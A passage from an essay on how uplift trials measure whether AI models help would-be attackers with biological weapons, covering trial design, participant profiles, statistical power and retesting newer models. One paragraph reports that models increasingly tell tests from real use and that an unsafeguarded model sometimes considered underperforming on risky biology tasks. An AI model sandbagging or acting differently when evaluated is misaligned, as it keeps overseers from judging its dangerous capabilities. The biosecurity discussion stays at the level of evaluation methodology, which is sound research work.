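Perhaps plan B hardly matters in biology, because most would-be attackers could not carry out plan A either. Active Site's trial supports this view, since more than nine in ten people in both groups failed even though the organisers had given them a task, a laboratory and the materials. A real novice would also have to obtain the laboratory and materials. Al-Qaeda's leaders had the idea of biological weapons but lacked materials and skill. Nobody made or tested the new molecules from the drug-design model.

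But practical skill may have been less of an obstacle in the trial than it first seemed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined one of the tasks for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The task began with choices that people could make at a computer, before any work by hand. The original analysis found that 56 of the AI users had requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that the rest had failed at the practical work.

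From the participants' notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent, rather than 21 per cent. People who make good choices may also be better at practical work, so the others might have done worse even with the right plan. Still, much of the trouble came from wrong advice, which the 2025 models often gave. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could well find a larger effect.

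Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial. The cell-growing task partly supports them, since more than half of the novices managed it without AI, even though the organisers had expected it to depend on skills usually learned from a mentor. But the low success rate on the whole sequence suggests that most people need longer than eight weeks to combine basic skills, at least with the advice available in 2025.

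None of these trials measures motive. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant about a page on an imaginary attacker's life and beliefs, and Active Site paid people by the hour. That is the only ethical way to run a trial, but it means that every participant has a reason to try. If hardly anyone outside the trials has one, attacks could be very rare even if a trial shows a large effect.

The counter-view is probably right for novices, so a trial of them that overlooks plan B misses little. It is less convincing for a group that already has skilled people, equipment and materials, because an idea could be the only thing it lacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly argues that states may gain less from AI in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement could matter more because they have the staff and laboratories to use it. Trials of novices therefore provide the least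 evidence about well-resourced groups, to which a new idea would be most useful.

### Too high or too low?

The researchers who run these trials don't know whether the errors, on balance, lead them to overestimate or underestimate what AI can do. One researcher who helped to run Active Site's trial thinks it may have underestimated this (METR, 2026). Many participants were slow to learn to use the models, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture. People outside the trial can also spend months building tools that make a model more useful.

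Better use of AI might not have helped as much as this suggests. People who used it more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial also made success easier than it would be for an attacker, especially by providing a free laboratory. If AI can't help someone obtain a laboratory, a trial that supplies one will overstate how much AI adds to the chance of a real attack.

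Bengio and colleagues warn that tests could miss dangerous abilities because models have become better at telling tests from real use. Anthropic noticed that a version of Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on risky biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this made little difference to its conclusions. Bengio and colleagues also report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the models would help novices much.

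### Choosing participants

A trial's participants represent some group of attackers, and organisers should say which. Zhang proposes that they write down the attacker's profile before the trial begins, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans. This would stop a company from testing one kind of person and drawing conclusions about another.

Judged by Zhang's six attributes, Active Site's trial simulated an unusual attacker. The novices had little technical skill, hardly any knowledge of the field and no organisation behind them, but they had a fully equipped laboratory, free materials and eight weeks to work. A lone attacker with that profile would be rare. A criminal or militant group that had paid for a laboratory would probably also look for someone who knew how to use it.

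Gupta and colleagues came closer to a consistent profile. Their biological attacker was a lone extremist with $7,500, and their participants had taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. They deliberately excluded complete beginners and people with more training. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the result can't be extended to trained biologists, whom AI might help more because they can spot bad advice.

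*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting results separately by type of user and by task (finding information, planning, solving problems, doing the practical work and recovering from failure). That would show whether AI removes the obstacle that matters for a particular group. But it would leave fewer people in each category, and it is already hard to detect an effect in these trials.

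Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. METR's researcher points out that experts are more difficult to recruit, and that success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. These trials also need more careful oversight, because a team that does well might learn how to do something dangerous.

### Leaving the approach open

Organisers can supply a goal and let participants decide how to reach it. Active Site partly did this by setting objectives without instructions and listing the useful materials among irrelevant ones. Anthropic went further by letting its teams choose the type of weapon. Unlike studies with a fixed plan, these designs can show whether AI leads people to a better approach. But the results are harder to compare, because experts have to judge between entirely different plans.

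Open searches for new ways to do harm are also riskier. If a participant finds a new way, the trial has created the information hazard it was meant to study. Trials with fixed tasks already take precautions. Active Site had an advisory board review the risks of publishing, and Reflection left some important points out of its scoring guide so that the guide would not help anyone do harm. An open search would need much tighter control, and its organisers might not be able to publish even the result.

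Studying a harmless problem avoids most of this danger. In another Anthropic exercise, six biologists, three of them plant-disease specialists, each worked with an AI expert to design ways to protect crops from an imaginary disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs outperformed every specialist pair. Independent graders estimated that the work, which took each pair 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

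This is striking evidence that AI can make up for missing expertise, even on a problem with many possible solutions. But the study had only six pairs, and graders estimated the time saved without comparing the pairs to people working without AI. Skill at protecting crops also may not carry over to planning an attack, which requires avoiding detection as well.

Organisers could measure how much an assigned idea helps by setting a harmless task and dividing people into four groups, which get AI, a suggested approach, both or neither. If AI helped mainly the people given the suggestion, it would be good at carrying out ideas but poor at supplying them. If it helped the others just as much, it might be supplying the idea too.

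To have the usual 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, a trial would need about 75 people in each group to detect the 15-point effect in the example, which is roughly the size of Active Site's groups. It would need about 8,000 in each group to detect the 1-point effect on plan A. A trial of realistic size could therefore show that AI had opened up a much better approach, but not that it had slightly improved a poor one.

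### Repeating trials with newer models

Even a well-designed trial soon goes out of date. Companies launched four leading models while Active Site's trial was running, and developers typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR's researcher therefore proposes a separate series of large trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model are still reliable.

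Finding people who can run an uplift trial is a bigger obstacle than money. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, and adding a group with another model is fairly easy once organisers have recruited people.

Smaller trials can be quicker, but their results are erratic. Section 2 of the online summary of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card reports a virology trial in which people averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. People did best with the newest model but worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, so a single comparison between neighbouring versions would be a poor guide to the trend.

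Researchers can also put the questions from an old trial to new models, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. This is much cheaper than recruiting new participants, and it shows which mistakes have disappeared. It doesn't show what people would do with the better advice, or whether they would now ask different questions.

A trial every six months makes sense only if the company can still act on the result, and it may be too late to act once people have downloaded the model. Reflection tested Beam before releasing it for download, but with only 20 people for five hours. Its laboratory trials for more capable models are still at an early stage.
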